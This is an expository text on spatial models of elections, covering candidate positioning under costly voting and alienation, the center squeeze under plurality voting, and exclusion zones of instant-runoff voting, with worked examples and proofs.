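A candidate who moves outward raises the stake for voters on her flank but loses some voters in the middle. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how strongly turnout responds to the stake. It is worthwhile if many people on the flank are close to indifferent about voting, but not if nearly everyone who might vote has already decided to do so. With uniformly distributed voters and a gap of Δ between the candidates, Wolf and Meir's equilibrium condition implies that a 1 percent larger stake raises turnout on the flank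 by Δ/(1 − Δ) percent.

The table gives the equilibrium for several distributions of costs, with uniform voters throughout.

| Share who vote when the stake is t | Rise in flank turnout from a 1% larger stake | Positions | Total turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| √t | 0.5% | 0.33 and 0.67 | 51.3% |
| t(2 − t)/2 | 0.73% | 0.29 and 0.71 | 26.9% |
| t/2 | 1% | 0.25 and 0.75 | 18.8% |
| t | 1% | 0.25 and 0.75 | 37.5% |
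| t² | 2% | 0.17 and 0.83 | 24.7% |

The candidates are farther apart when turnout responds more to the stake, but total turnout has no clear relation to the distance between them. In the second row, half of the electorate never votes and turnout is lower than with uniform costs, yet the candidates are closer together. Those who vote tend to have low costs, so a larger stake brings out relatively few new voters.

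### Converging on the mean

In *The Pure Theory of Large Two Candidate Elections*, Ledyard (1984) also gives each voter a private cost of voting, but his candidates converge. Voters multiply their stake by the chance that their vote will decide the election. Both candidates choose the policy that minimizes the electorate's total loss, and nobody votes because the platforms are identical.

To see why total losses matter, suppose every voter puts the chance of being decisive at the same small number, p. She votes if p times her stake exceeds her cost of voting. Because p is small, only people with very low costs vote, and within that narrow range of costs the share who turn out is roughly proportional to the stake. A candidate's vote is then proportional to the sum of her supporters' stakes, so she is ahead if her supporters would gain more in total from her victory than the other candidate's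 supporters would lose. The platform that is better for the electorate as a whole therefore wins, and neither candidate can safely offer anything but the best one.

With squared losses, that platform is the mean of the voters' ideal points. In the lopsided electorate described earlier, the median beat the mean with about 54 percent of the vote when everyone voted. With costly voting, the other 46 percent have more at stake in total, so they turn out at a higher rate and the mean wins. *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare* (2012) proves a similar result for large elections with fixed alternatives. The result holds under simple majority rule but not under any rule that requires a larger majority.

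Melvin Hinich had already argued in 1977 that the median voter result was an "artifact", using a different kind of uncertainty. In his model and later versions of it, voters have likes and dislikes that are unrelated to policy and that candidates cannot observe. Moving a platform closer to a voter's views makes that voter somewhat more likely to support the candidate, but never certain to. If voters' losses grow with the square of their distance from a platform, a small move matters more to distant voters, so their votes respond more. Both candidates then move to the mean of the voters' positions, provided that the unobserved likes and dislikes have the same distribution for everyone. If the distributions differ, voters who are more easily swayed count for more. In the standard model, only voters at the midpoint between the candidates change their votes.

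Hinich's conclusion requires a good deal of randomness in how people vote. De Donder and Gallego cite a proof by Laussel and Le Breton that this kind of model has no equilibrium in fixed positions when voters are almost predictable. Hinich's result therefore does not show that a little randomness moves candidates from the median to the mean.

Ledyard and Wolf and Meir both let people abstain because voting is costly, so abstention alone cannot explain why their candidates behave differently. Wolf and Meir emphasize that their own voters act as if they were certain to decide the election. However, this cannot be the whole explanation. If costs are uniform and every voter multiplies her stake by the same p, all vote totals are multiplied by p, and candidates who want the most votes still stand at 1/4 and 3/4. (This argument does not cover a chance of being decisive that changes with the platforms.)

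The more important difference is that Ledyard's candidates seek a lead over their rivals, while Wolf and Meir's care only about their own vote totals. Suppose the candidates are at 1/4 and 3/4 and the left one moves to 1/2. Her vote falls from 18.75 percent of the electorate to 14.1 percent, but her rival's falls from 18.75 to 7.8, so she would win by almost two to one. In Wolf and Meir's model she stays at 1/4, where the two tie, only because she gets more votes there.

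Wolf and Meir consider maximizing votes a reasonable aim where public funding or seats depend on the number of votes. It is less convincing in a winner-take-all race. They prove that if candidates maximize their lead instead, both choose the median, whatever the distributions of voters and costs. Candidates who care partly about their lead fall in between. For example, if each counts a vote for her rival as half a vote lost, and voters and costs are uniformly distributed, the candidates' positions are 0.375 and 0.625.

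Candidates who seek a lead end up at the median in this model, instead of the mean, because losses equal the distance, not its square. So Wolf and Meir's candidates separate because they pursue votes for their own sake, while squared losses move Ledyard's candidates from the median to the mean.

### Alienated voters

In the basic costly-voting model, a voter at the far end of a candidate's flank is as likely to vote as one next to the candidate. Wolf and Meir also consider alienation, which makes people less willing to vote for a distant candidate, even if the other candidate is worse. They subtract α times the voter's distance to her preferred candidate from her stake.

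A candidate's most extreme supporters are now the first to stay home, as Downs supposed, and she can bring them back by moving toward them. If voters and costs are uniformly distributed and both candidates want the most votes, one stands at 1/(4 + α) and the other at 1 − 1/(4 + α). When α = 1, they stand at 0.2 and 0.8, and turnout is 32 percent. As α grows, the candidates approach the ends of the line.

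Alienation can also keep candidates apart when they care only about their lead. Each candidate's supporters form a cluster around her, and voters too far away on either side stay home. When voters and costs are uniform and α = 1, the candidates tie at any two positions between 1/3 and 2/3, and neither can gain a lead by moving, so every such pair is an equilibrium, including both standing at the median. If the candidates also care even slightly about the size of their own vote, only the equilibrium with the widest gap remains, and they stand close to 1/3 and 2/3.

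This balance fails if voters are not uniformly distributed. Suppose one candidate is at the median of a symmetric electorate and the other is slightly to the left. The left candidate's supporters extend farther from the centre than her rival's do. She wins if the density of voters dips in the middle, because there are more voters farther out, and loses if it peaks there, because there are fewer. So for any amount of alienation, the median is not an equilibrium when the density dips in the middle.

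Downs was therefore right that a two-peaked electorate can keep candidates from converging even when they only want to win, if extreme voters are alienated. But he was too optimistic in expecting the parties to settle somewhere else. Wolf and Meir prove, with computer assistance, that for an electorate heavily concentrated at both ends of the line, there is no equilibrium in fixed positions when α = 1, because wherever one candidate stands, the other can find a position that beats her.

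### A personal advantage

Political scientists use the word valence for qualities that all voters value in a candidate, such as honesty, experience or a familiar name. If two candidates take the same position, everyone votes for the one with the advantage, so the weaker candidate must take a different position to have any chance. Suppose the median is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, the favourite is at 0.5, and voters choose her unless her rival is nearer by more than 0.02. The rival is certain to lose at 0.5, but a rival at 0.53 wins whenever the median is to the right of 0.525, which happens 37.5 percent of the time. The favourite would then want to move to 0.53, and the rival would want to move away again. Timothy Groseclose showed in 2001 that if both candidates care only about winning, even a tiny advantage leaves no equilibrium in fixed positions. Enriqueta Aragones and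 Thomas Palfrey (2002) let the candidates choose positions at random instead, and found that the favourite tends to be more moderate than her rival.

Groseclose found the same pattern when candidates also care about policy. De Donder and Gallego report that a small advantage draws the favourite toward the expected median and pushes her rival away from it. A large advantage lets the favourite move back toward her own ideal point, because she can lose some votes and still be likely to win. Adams, Merrill and Grofman object that the weaker candidate moves to the extreme only if the candidates are more uncertain about the median than is realistic in American elections. If the candidates know exactly where the median is, a personal advantage can instead let the favourite move off centre. With the median at 0.5 and an advantage worth 0.05, a favourite who prefers left-wing policies can stand at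 0.45 and still beat a rival at 0.5.

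## Three or more candidates under plurality voting

A third candidate can change who wins even if no voter changes her mind and no other candidate moves. Suppose voters are uniformly distributed from 0 to 1 and only C, at 0.4, and D, at 0.85, are running. C wins with 62.5 percent of the vote. If a third candidate enters, the winner depends on the third candidate's position.

| Newcomer's position | Winner |
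|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | C |
| 0.1 to 0.35 | D |
| 0.35 to 0.4 | The newcomer |
| Right of 0.4 | C |

A newcomer to the left of C does not affect D, who keeps 37.5 percent because the boundary between C and D stays at 0.625. C's share shrinks to half the distance between the newcomer and D, which is less than D's share if the newcomer is to the right of 0.1. A newcomer between 0.35 and 0.4 takes enough of C's voters to beat both C and D. A newcomer to the right of C takes votes from D, and C wins with at least 40 percent.

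Political scientists call a losing candidate who changes the winner a spoiler. A newcomer at 0.2 or 0.3 is a spoiler here, and her entry leaves her own supporters worse off, because they all prefer C to D and D wins.

### The center squeeze

The **center squeeze** is a middle candidate's loss of first-choice votes to rivals on both sides. It follows from the vote-share formula. A middle candidate has a boundary on each side, and each boundary moves toward her as the rival on that side comes closer. The leftmost and rightmost candidates have only one boundary each and keep all the voters between them and their end of the line.

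Tomlinson, Namjoshi and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating Electoral Success*, give the example of candidates at 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3 with voters spread uniformly between 0 and 1. The middle candidate is at the median and would beat either rival in a two-way race with 58.3 percent of the vote. In the three-way race, she gets only the voters between 5/12 and 7/12, or 16.7 percent, and each rival gets 41.7 percent.

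If three candidates stand at x, y and z, from left to right, and voters are spread uniformly from 0 to 1, the left candidate gets (x + y)/2 of the vote and the middle one gets (z − x)/2. The middle candidate therefore beats the left one only if z − y is greater than 2x, which means the gap between her and her right-hand rival must be more than twice the space to the left of her left-hand rival. Likewise, she beats the right-hand rival only if y − x is greater than 2(1 − z). She escapes the squeeze and wins if both conditions hold. With candidates at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, she wins with 40 percent of the vote, but at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 she comes last with 30 percent.

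The squeeze on candidates in the middle gets worse when all the candidates are close to the centre. *Replicating Electoral Success* shows that if every candidate is between 1/4 and 3/4, only the leftmost or the rightmost can win, however many are running. Any candidate with neighbours on both sides gets a vote share equal to half the distance between those neighbours, which is less than a quarter. The leftmost and rightmost candidates each get more than a quarter, because more than a quarter of the voters are between each of them and the nearest end of the line.

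In *A comparison of efficiency of multicandidate electoral systems*, Merrill (1984) simulated elections and found that plurality voting did poorly at electing the Condorcet winner. In *A statistical model for Condorcet efficiency based on simulation*, Merrill (1985) varied how widely the candidates were spread relative to the voters and found that the squeeze on centrist candidates was stronger when the candidates were closer together.

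### The same candidates in other electorates

A squeezed candidate can still win if enough voters are in the narrow interval left to her. In the running example, with candidates at 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.85, C always wins the voters between 0.35 and 0.625, but how many there are depends on the voter distribution.

Tomlinson and colleagues compare three electorates whose voters follow Beta distributions, which are defined on [0,1] and have two parameters. When the parameters are equal, the distribution is symmetric and its median is 0.5. Voters are then spread uniformly if both parameters are 1, concentrated near the middle if they are above 1, and concentrated near the ends if they are below 1.

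- **Beta(2,2)** has a single hump in the middle, with 69 percent of voters between 0.25 and 0.75. The share of voters at or to the left of x is F(x) = 3x² − 2x³.
- **Beta(1/2,1/2)** is lowest in the middle and rises steeply at both ends, with only 33 percent of voters between 0.25 and 0.75. Here F(x) = (2/π) arcsin √x.

Putting the midpoints 0.25, 0.35 and 0.625 into these formulas gives the following vote shares.

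| Candidate | Beta(2,2) | Uniform | Beta(1/2,1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.2) | 15.6% | 25.0% | 33.3% |
| B (0.3) | 12.6% | 10.0% | 7.0% |
| C (0.4) | 40.2% | 27.5% | 17.7% |
| D (0.85) | 31.6% | 37.5% | 42.0% |

C is the candidate nearest to the median in all three electorates, and would win every two-way vote in each of them. But C wins the plurality election only when voters cluster in the middle. D wins the other two, and does best when voters cluster at the ends. (If voters ranked the candidates and officials used instant-runoff voting, C would win the first two elections and A the third.)

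Having more voters near the center helps a moderate candidate but does not guarantee her victory. Suppose one candidate is at 0.5 and two rivals are equally far from her on either side. With uniform voters, she wins if the rivals are more than 0.33 away. With Beta(2,2) voters, she wins if they are more than about 0.23 away. Rivals at 0.3 and 0.7 therefore still beat her, with 35.2 percent each to her 29.6. With Beta(1/2,1/2) voters, she cannot win outright, since even rivals at the extremes of 0 and 1 tie with her.

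### Almost any position can win

If voters are spread uniformly between 0 and 1 and candidates stand at 0.25, 0.65 and 0.75, the boundaries between their supporters are at 0.45 and 0.7. The candidate at 0.25 wins with 45 percent of the vote, against 25 percent for the candidate at 0.65 and 30 percent for the candidate at 0.75. The candidate at 0.65 is the most moderate of the three and would beat the candidate at 0.25 in a two-way vote with 55 percent.

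The same outcome can occur with candidates much closer to the ends of the line. With candidates at 0.05, 0.93 and 0.95, the one at 0.05 wins with 49 percent, although a majority prefers the one at 0.93. In general, two similar candidates on one side can lose to a single candidate on the other side who is slightly more extreme than the more moderate of the two.

Tomlinson and colleagues proved a stronger result in 2023. With uniform voters and any starting set of candidates, adding more candidates can make any candidate who is not at 0 or 1 win.

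For example, suppose a candidate at 0.1 loses to one at 0.5 by 30 percent to 70. Candidates at 0.52, 0.7 and 0.9 then enter the race.

| Position | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 21% |
| 0.52 | – | 10% |
| 0.7 | – | 19% |
| 0.9 | – | 20% |

The candidate at 0.1 wins without gaining a vote, because the newcomers take 49 points from her rival and none from her.

The general proof uses the same idea. It first adds candidates at 0 and 1, so that the chosen candidate has a neighbour on each side. It then leaves the gaps next to her empty and fills the rest of the line with new candidates, packed so closely that each gets very few votes. The chosen candidate gets half of each gap. Each of her neighbours gets fewer votes than she does, because they get half of only one gap plus a very small part of the line on their other side.

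With other voter distributions, one half of a gap may contain far more voters than the other, so this construction can fail. The general proof therefore starts by adding a candidate on each side of the chosen one, at a distance δ small enough that the density of voters hardly varies between them. If the density there stays within 25% of f, its value at the chosen candidate's position, she gets more than 0.75δf. Each neighbour gets less than 0.625δf from the side facing her, and packing the rest of the line with candidates leaves them almost nothing from the other side. This works for any continuous distribution that has some voters everywhere between 0 and 1.

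These results mean that plurality voting has no useful exclusion zone. *Exclusion Zones of Instant Runoff Voting* (Tomlinson, Ugander and Kleinberg, 2025) defines an **exclusion zone** as a set of positions that must contain the winner if it contains any candidate. If a voting rule always elects the Condorcet winner and voters are distributed symmetrically, every interval centred on 0.5 is an exclusion zone, including the single point 0.5. Under plurality voting with uniform voters, the smallest exclusion zone is the entire line except its two endpoints.

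If no two candidates share a position, a candidate at 0 cannot win, because she and her neighbour split the voters between them equally and the neighbour also gets some voters on the other side. If candidates may share a position, a candidate at 0 can win. For example, if one candidate is at 0 and three are at 0.6, the one at 0 wins with 30 percent of the vote and the other three get 23.3 percent each.

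### Three candidates at random

The theorem shows what can happen if someone chooses the candidates' positions, but not how often extreme candidates win. To find that frequency, we can draw candidates at random from the same uniform distribution as the voters.

Three random candidates divide the line into four gaps. By the rule above, the middle candidate wins if each inner gap is more than twice as large as the outer gap at the opposite end. These two conditions are independent and each holds with probability 1/3, so the middle candidate wins with probability 1/9 and comes last with probability 4/9. McCune and Wilson (2025) note in *Instant Runoff Voting and the Reinforcement Paradox* that in such models the middle candidate often gets the fewest votes even when she is the closest to the median voter.

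It does not follow that extreme positions usually win, because the leftmost or rightmost candidate may herself be near the median. Tomlinson and colleagues worked out the exact density of the winner's position:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} \frac{x^2}{2} + 4x & \text{for } 0 \le x \le \frac{1}{3} \\ -13x^2 + 13x - \frac{3}{2} & \text{for } \frac{1}{3} \le x \le \frac{1}{2} \end{cases}$$

The density is zero at the left end of the line, rises almost linearly to 1.39 at 1/3, and then curves to a peak of 1.75 at the median. The right half mirrors the left. A density of 1 would mean that candidates at that position win their fair share of elections.

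The formula adds up the ways a candidate at a given position can win. The table shows how often she wins as the leftmost, middle or rightmost of the three, as a percentage of all elections in which she stands at that position.

| Position | Wins as leftmost | Wins as middle | Wins as rightmost | Wins in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 13.5% |
| 0.25 | 25.0% | 3.1% | 6.3% | 34.4% |
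| 0.4 | 30.7% | 7.3% | 16.0% | 54.0% |
| 0.5 | 25.0% | 8.3% | 25.0% | 58.3% |

A candidate at 0.5 has both rivals on the same side half the time, in which case she always wins. The other half of the time she is between them and wins only one time in six. A candidate at 0.1 is rarely between her rivals, since she is the leftmost 81 percent of the time, but she has few voters to her left. When she is the leftmost, she wins only if her rivals divide the rest of the electorate fairly evenly.

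With three random candidates, plurality voting still favours moderates. The winner is on average 0.17 from the median, compared with 0.25 for a randomly chosen candidate. The candidate nearest the median is on average 0.125 away, so plurality voting does not always elect the most moderate candidate.

### More candidates, less moderate winners

Adding candidates makes it more likely that somebody is close to the median, but also that she is squeezed between rivals on both sides. With k random candidates, the chance that one at 0.5 has all her rivals on the same side is (1/2)<sup>k−2</sup>, which is 1/2 for three candidates, 1/8 for five and less than half a percent for ten. In larger fields, the distribution of winners' positions has two peaks, which move outward as the number of candidates grows. *Replicating Electoral Success* finds that candidates who copy the positions of past winners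 gather at the centre if up to four run in each election, but not if five or more do.

The pattern also appears in less regular electorates. *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* uses survey data to construct an electorate for each American state and the District of Columbia, on a line of length 1. In one version, voters typically cluster around liberal, middle and conservative positions. In another, most of the middle group moves left or right according to party, leaving two peaks. For each electorate, the study simulates 100,000 elections with three or four randomly chosen voters as candidates. The table gives average distances from the median voter.

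| Electorate and candidate | Three candidates | Four candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Three peaks, plurality winner | 0.148 | 0.156 |
| Three peaks, nearest candidate | 0.110 | 0.086 |
| Two peaks, plurality winner | 0.180 | 0.197 |
| Two peaks, nearest candidate | 0.124 | 0.101 |

With four candidates instead of three, the candidate nearest the median is closer to it, but the plurality winner is farther away. In the two-peaked electorates with four candidates, the winner is almost twice as far from the median as the nearest candidate.

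Tomlinson and colleagues prove that when voters and candidates are uniformly distributed, the distribution of the winner's position approaches the uniform distribution as the number of candidates grows. With many candidates, moderates therefore lose their advantage, and a candidate near 0.05 has about the same chance of winning as one near 0.5.

The proof first bends the line into a circle. Each candidate gets the voters in the nearer half of the gap on each side of her. All points on a circle are equivalent, so if the candidates are placed at random, the winner is equally likely to be anywhere. Cutting the circle at one point turns it back into a line and changes the vote totals of only the two candidates next to the cut. If neither of them wins before or after the cut, the winner is the same on the line as on the circle.

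It remains to show that these two candidates almost never win when the field is large. Mathematicians have long studied the lengths of the pieces when someone breaks a stick at random points. Here the candidates are the breaking points, and k of them produce n = k + 1 pieces. A candidate's vote is half the combined length of two neighbouring pieces. The chance that it exceeds z/n is approximately e<sup>−2z</sup>(1 + 2z). With about n candidates, the largest vote should be near the value of z at which this chance is 1/n, and solving for z gives a winning share of about

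$$\frac{\log n + \log\log n}{2n},$$

where log is the natural logarithm. For 100 candidates this is about 3 percent, three times the average share. The two candidates next to the cut are just two out of many, and their votes are very unlikely to be that large. The proof shows that each stays below (log k)/(2k) with a probability that approaches 1, while the winning share exceeds that amount with a probability that also approaches 1.

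In a very large field of randomly placed candidates, the winner is the one with the widest gaps between her and her neighbors. Her distance from the median hardly matters, because gaps of any given size are equally likely everywhere on the line.

### Sincere voters and fixed candidates

These results assume that voters vote for the candidate they like best, whatever her chances of winning, and that candidates neither move nor withdraw. Some smaller departures from the model make little difference. In the four-candidate simulations with two-peaked electorates, the winner's average distance from the median rises from 0.197 to 0.203 if people vote only when some candidate is within 0.14 of them, and to 0.212 if everyone votes but each voter misjudges each candidate's position by a random amount of up to 0.14.

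Deliberate responses by voters or candidates can matter much more. In the example with candidates at 0.25, 0.65 and 0.75, all the supporters of the candidate at 0.75 prefer the one at 0.65 to the one at 0.25. The candidate at 0.65 would win if slightly more than two thirds of them voted for her, or if the candidate at 0.75 withdrew. The theorem about added candidates is even more sensitive to such responses, since it may require dozens of candidates to stay in the race with almost no support.

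If the other two candidates stayed put, the candidate at 0.65 could not win by moving. She would get 25 percent of the vote anywhere between them and less outside them, though her position could determine which of them won.

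## Instant-runoff voting and the elimination of middle candidates

Under instant-runoff voting, a candidate squeezed between rivals on both sides can recover, because an eliminated candidate's ballots pass to her neighbours on the line. This can reunite votes that similar candidates split under plurality voting. But a middle candidate receives these votes only if she is still in the race, and she is eliminated if she has the fewest votes at any stage, even if she would beat every remaining candidate in a two-way vote.

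### The running example, round by round

The table follows the count in the three electorates from the previous section, with candidates at 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.85.

| Electorate and round | A (0.2) | B (0.3) | C (0.4) | D (0.85) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(2,2), round 1 | 15.6% | 12.6% | 40.2% | 31.6% |
| Round 2 | 21.6% | – | 46.8% | 31.6% |
| Round 3 | – | – | 68.4% | 31.6% |
| Uniform, round 1 | 25.0% | 10.0% | 27.5% | 37.5% |
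| Round 2 | 30.0% | – | 32.5% | 37.5% |
| Round 3 | – | – | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| Beta(1/2,1/2), round 1 | 33.3% | 7.0% | 17.7% | 42.0% |
| Round 2 | 36.9% | – | 21.1% | 42.0% |
| Round 3 | 51.6% | – | – | 48.4% |

B is eliminated first in every electorate, and her voters split between A and C at 0.3. In the first two electorates, A is eliminated next. All of A's voters prefer C to D, so C wins easily, whereas plurality voting elects D when voters are uniformly distributed.

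When voters cluster at the ends, C finishes last in the second round. C's voters to the left of 0.525 then go to A and the rest go to D, giving A just enough votes to win. C would have beaten either candidate head-to-head, with 63.1 percent of the vote against A and 58.0 percent against D.

### An exclusion zone for uniform voters

Tomlinson and colleagues proved in 2023 that, when voters are uniformly distributed, the interval [1/6, 5/6] is an exclusion zone of instant-runoff voting. This means that if at least one candidate stands in the interval, the winner does too. D stood just outside it, at 0.85, and so could not have won the uniform election however A, B and C split the vote.

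The proof uses the last candidate left in the zone, at position x. The count eliminates one candidate at a time, so if nobody in the zone has won yet, at some point only one candidate must remain there. There are two cases.

- **She has rivals on both sides.** The nearest on the left is below 1/6 and the nearest on the right is above 5/6. Her share is half the distance between them, which is more than half of 2/3, or 1/3. At least three candidates remain, and they cannot all have more than a third of the vote, so somebody else is last.
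- **All her rivals are on one side.** Suppose they are on the right, above 5/6. Since x is at least 1/6, the midpoint between her and the nearest rival is above 1/2. She has a majority and wins.

She therefore survives until one side is empty, and then she wins.

No symmetric interval narrower than [1/6, 5/6] guarantees that the winner comes from inside it whenever it contains a candidate. Suppose three candidates are at c, 1/2 and 1 − c, where c is slightly more than 1/6 and the outer two are outside the interval. The middle candidate gets 1/2 − c of the vote, which is less than a third, and each of the others gets 1/4 + c/2, which is more than a third. The middle candidate is eliminated, and one of the other two wins.

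A lopsided zone cannot be smaller either. Tomlinson and colleagues showed in 2025 that, for any voting rule, one of any two exclusion zones contains the other. If neither contained the other, each would include a position outside the other, and both candidates would have to win a two-candidate race between those positions. Each voting rule therefore has a single smallest zone that lies inside all its others.

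The protection is limited, since a candidate at 0.17 can still win when a rival stands at the median. But a candidate outside the zone can win only if every rival is at least as extreme. The argument about the last candidate works for any interval [c, 1 − c] with c at most 1/6, because a wider interval only increases her minimum share. If every candidate is in the outer sixths of the line, we can choose c so that the interval contains only the most moderate of them, and she wins.

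The chance that no candidate is in the zone falls quickly as the field grows. If k candidates take positions at random, it is (1/3)<sup>k</sup>, or 3.7 percent for three candidates and 0.4 percent for five. Under plurality voting, about a third of winners in a very large field are outside the zone.

### Clustered and polarized electorates

For other symmetric electorates, the question is still whether the last candidate in the interval [c, 1 − c] can fall to a third of the vote or less. Her worst case is to have one rival just outside each end of the interval. Tomlinson and colleagues show that the interval is an exclusion zone if, for every x from c to 1/2,

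$$F\left(\frac{x+1-c}{2}\right) - F\left(\frac{x+c}{2}\right) > \frac{1}{3}.$$

The left-hand side is the share of voters between her two midpoints. Those midpoints are always 1/2 − c apart, and both move half as far as she does. If voters are uniformly distributed, the interval between the midpoints contains the same share of them wherever she stands. In other electorates, the position at which she is weakest depends on how voters are distributed.

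If voters cluster in the centre, the candidate is weakest at the edge of the interval. At x = c, her voters run from c to 1/2, which gives her a share of 1/2 − F(c). This is at least a third if no more than a sixth of the electorate is to the left of c. The zone therefore covers the middle two-thirds of the voters, who occupy less of the line than in the uniform case. For Beta(2,2) voters it runs from 0.259 to 0.741, so B and C are inside it and A and D are not. The condition is sufficient but not quite necessary here, so the smallest zone might be narrower. The difference is small, because a candidate at 0.5 gets only 32.5 percent against rivals at 0.28 and 0.72 and is eliminated first.

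If voters become denser toward the ends, a candidate at the median is the weakest, since her supporters come from the thinnest part of the electorate. Her share is then 1 − 2F(1/4 + c/2). This is at least a third when

$$c \le 2\left(F^{-1}(1/3) - \tfrac{1}{4}\right),$$

where F<sup>−1</sup>(1/3) is the point with a third of the voters to its left. Such a c can be positive only if fewer than a third of voters are to the left of 1/4. Suppose the density falls steadily from 1.5 at each end of the line to 0.5 in the middle. Then 31.25 percent of voters are to the left of 1/4, and the zone runs from 0.043 to 0.957. Instant-runoff voting still protects moderates in this electorate, but only against candidates at the very ends.

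The protection disappears when exactly a third of the voters are to the left of 1/4, as with Beta(1/2,1/2), and it reverses when more than a third are. Suppose in that case that c is at least 2F<sup>−1</sup>(1/3), and that at least one candidate stands in [0, c] and another in [1 − c, 1]. When only one candidate remains in [0, c], she gets at least the voters to the left of c/2, who are a third of the electorate or more, so she cannot have the fewest votes while anyone remains in the middle. The same is true on the right. Every candidate between the two intervals is therefore eliminated before either interval is empty, and the winner comes from one of the two intervals.

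The two-peaked electorate used earlier, with 45 percent of voters between 0.1 and 0.3 and another 45 percent between 0.7 and 0.9, is just past this threshold because 33.75 percent of its voters are to the left of 1/4. A candidate at the median loses even if her two rivals stand at 0 and 1. They get 33.75 percent each and she gets 32.5 percent. She would beat either of them alone by almost two to one. If the same two groups were within 0.1 of the ends, c would be 0.148, and one candidate in each outer stretch of that length would be enough to keep any candidate between the two stretches from winning.

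These results are for symmetric electorates. Tomlinson and colleagues expect the same argument to produce zones in lopsided ones, but with less tidy boundaries.

### Which rule elects the more extreme winner

An exclusion zone limits how extreme a winner can be, but it does not determine whether instant-runoff or plurality voting elects the more moderate candidate in a particular election. Tomlinson and colleagues proved that if voters are distributed symmetrically and there are no ties, the instant-runoff winner is never more extreme than the plurality winner with up to four candidates, but can be with five or more.

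With one or two candidates, plurality and instant-runoff voting elect the same candidate. With three, the plurality winner, P, cannot be more moderate than the instant-runoff winner, W. Suppose P were more moderate. The third candidate would be eliminated first, because P has the most first choices and W goes on to win. P would then beat W, because she is nearer to the median, so W could not be the instant-runoff winner.

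With four candidates, P would again beat W if they met in the last round, so P must be eliminated before then. P began with the most votes, so she cannot be eliminated first. She must be eliminated second, after a candidate G, leaving W to face the fourth candidate, H. Both W and H must therefore have overtaken P with G's ballots, which is possible only if G stood directly between W and H, with P to one side of all three. P's neighbour is then either W or H.

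- **W.** P is nearer to the median than W, so more than half the voters are on P's side of the midpoint between them. P has a majority from the start.
- **H.** H stands between P and W, so H is also nearer to the median than W and beats W in the last round.

Either way, W loses. We use symmetry only to ensure that the candidate nearer to 1/2 wins a two-way vote. If we measure extremeness by distance from the median voter instead, the same argument works for any electorate under the nearest-candidate rule.

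Grofman and Feld (2004), in *If you like the alternative vote (a.k.a. the instant runoff)*, had already proved a related result that requires only single-peaked preferences. With up to four candidates, instant-runoff voting elects the median voter's favourite whenever plurality voting does. Tomlinson and colleagues' theorem also covers elections in which plurality voting elects someone else.

Both papers give five-candidate counterexamples. The table uses Tomlinson and colleagues' version with uniformly distributed voters, but with one candidate at 0.21 instead of 0.2 to avoid a tie in the last round.

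| Position | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11.0% | 11.0% | – | – |
| 0.21 | 24.5% | 24.5% | 35.5% | 50.5% |
| 0.5 | 29.5% | 29.5% | 29.5% | – |
| 0.8 | 25.0% | 35.0% | 35.0% | 49.5% |
| 1 | 10.0% | – | – | – |

The candidate at the median has the most first choices and would win under plurality voting. The two extreme candidates help her by taking votes from her neighbours. Once they are eliminated, all their ballots transfer to those neighbours, so she falls from first place to last among the remaining candidates even though her vote count stays the same. The winner, at 0.21, is still inside the exclusion zone.

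### Three random candidates

To see how much difference the rule makes on average, we can again draw three candidates at random from the same uniform distribution as the voters. A middle candidate now has an easier task. Under plurality voting she must outpoll both rivals, but under instant-runoff voting she survives the first round if she outpolls either of them. Tomlinson and colleagues derived the density of the instant-runoff winner's position:

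$$f(x) = \begin{cases} 12x^2 & \text{for } 0 \le x \le \frac{1}{6} \\ 48x^2 - 12x + 1 & \text{for } \frac{1}{6} \le x \le \frac{1}{4} \\ -48x^2 + 36x - 5 & \text{for } \frac{1}{4} \le x \le \frac{1}{3} \\ -12x^2 + 12x - 1 & \text{for } \frac{1}{3} \le x \le \frac{1}{2} \end{cases}$$

The right half mirrors the left. A candidate's chance of winning from a given position is the density there divided by three. The last column gives the chance that she is the closest of the three candidates to the median.

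| Position | Wins under plurality | Wins under instant runoff | Is nearest to the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13.5% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 0.25 | 34.4% | 33.3% | 25.0% |
| 0.4 | 54.0% | 62.7% | 64.0% |
| 0.5 | 58.3% | 66.7% | 100% |

At 0.1, the last two columns agree exactly, because a candidate outside the exclusion zone wins only if she is the most moderate. At 0.5, a candidate with a rival on each side wins one time in three under instant-runoff voting, compared with one in six under plurality voting. Wherever her rivals stand, counting all cases together, a candidate at the median still loses a third of the time.

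With three candidates, the variance of the winner's position is 23/540 (0.043) under plurality voting and 25/864 (0.029) under instant-runoff voting. Because the average position is 1/2, which is also the median, the variance equals the average squared distance from the median. It is 47 percent higher under plurality voting than under instant-runoff voting. If the candidate nearest the median always won, the variance would be 1/40 (0.025), so instant-runoff voting closes most of the gap between plurality voting and the most moderate result possible.

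### Condorcet methods as a benchmark

A Condorcet method is any voting rule that elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. In a one-dimensional model, the Condorcet winner is the candidate nearest to the median voter. The smallest exclusion zone of a Condorcet method is the median position alone, however polarized the electorate is.

Some rules that don't always elect the Condorcet winner do so when voters and candidates lie on a line. One is the Coombs rule, which eliminates the candidate with the most last choices instead of the one with the fewest first choices. Grofman and Feld proved that it always elects the Condorcet winner when preferences are single-peaked and voters rank sincerely. Only the leftmost and rightmost remaining candidates can be anyone's last choice, so the rule never eliminates a candidate between them. If the Condorcet winner is at one end, more than half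 the voters rank her first and the candidate at the opposite end last, so the opposite candidate is eliminated. In the running example, the Coombs rule elects C in all three electorates. However, voters can easily exploit the rule by ranking their favourite's strongest rival last.

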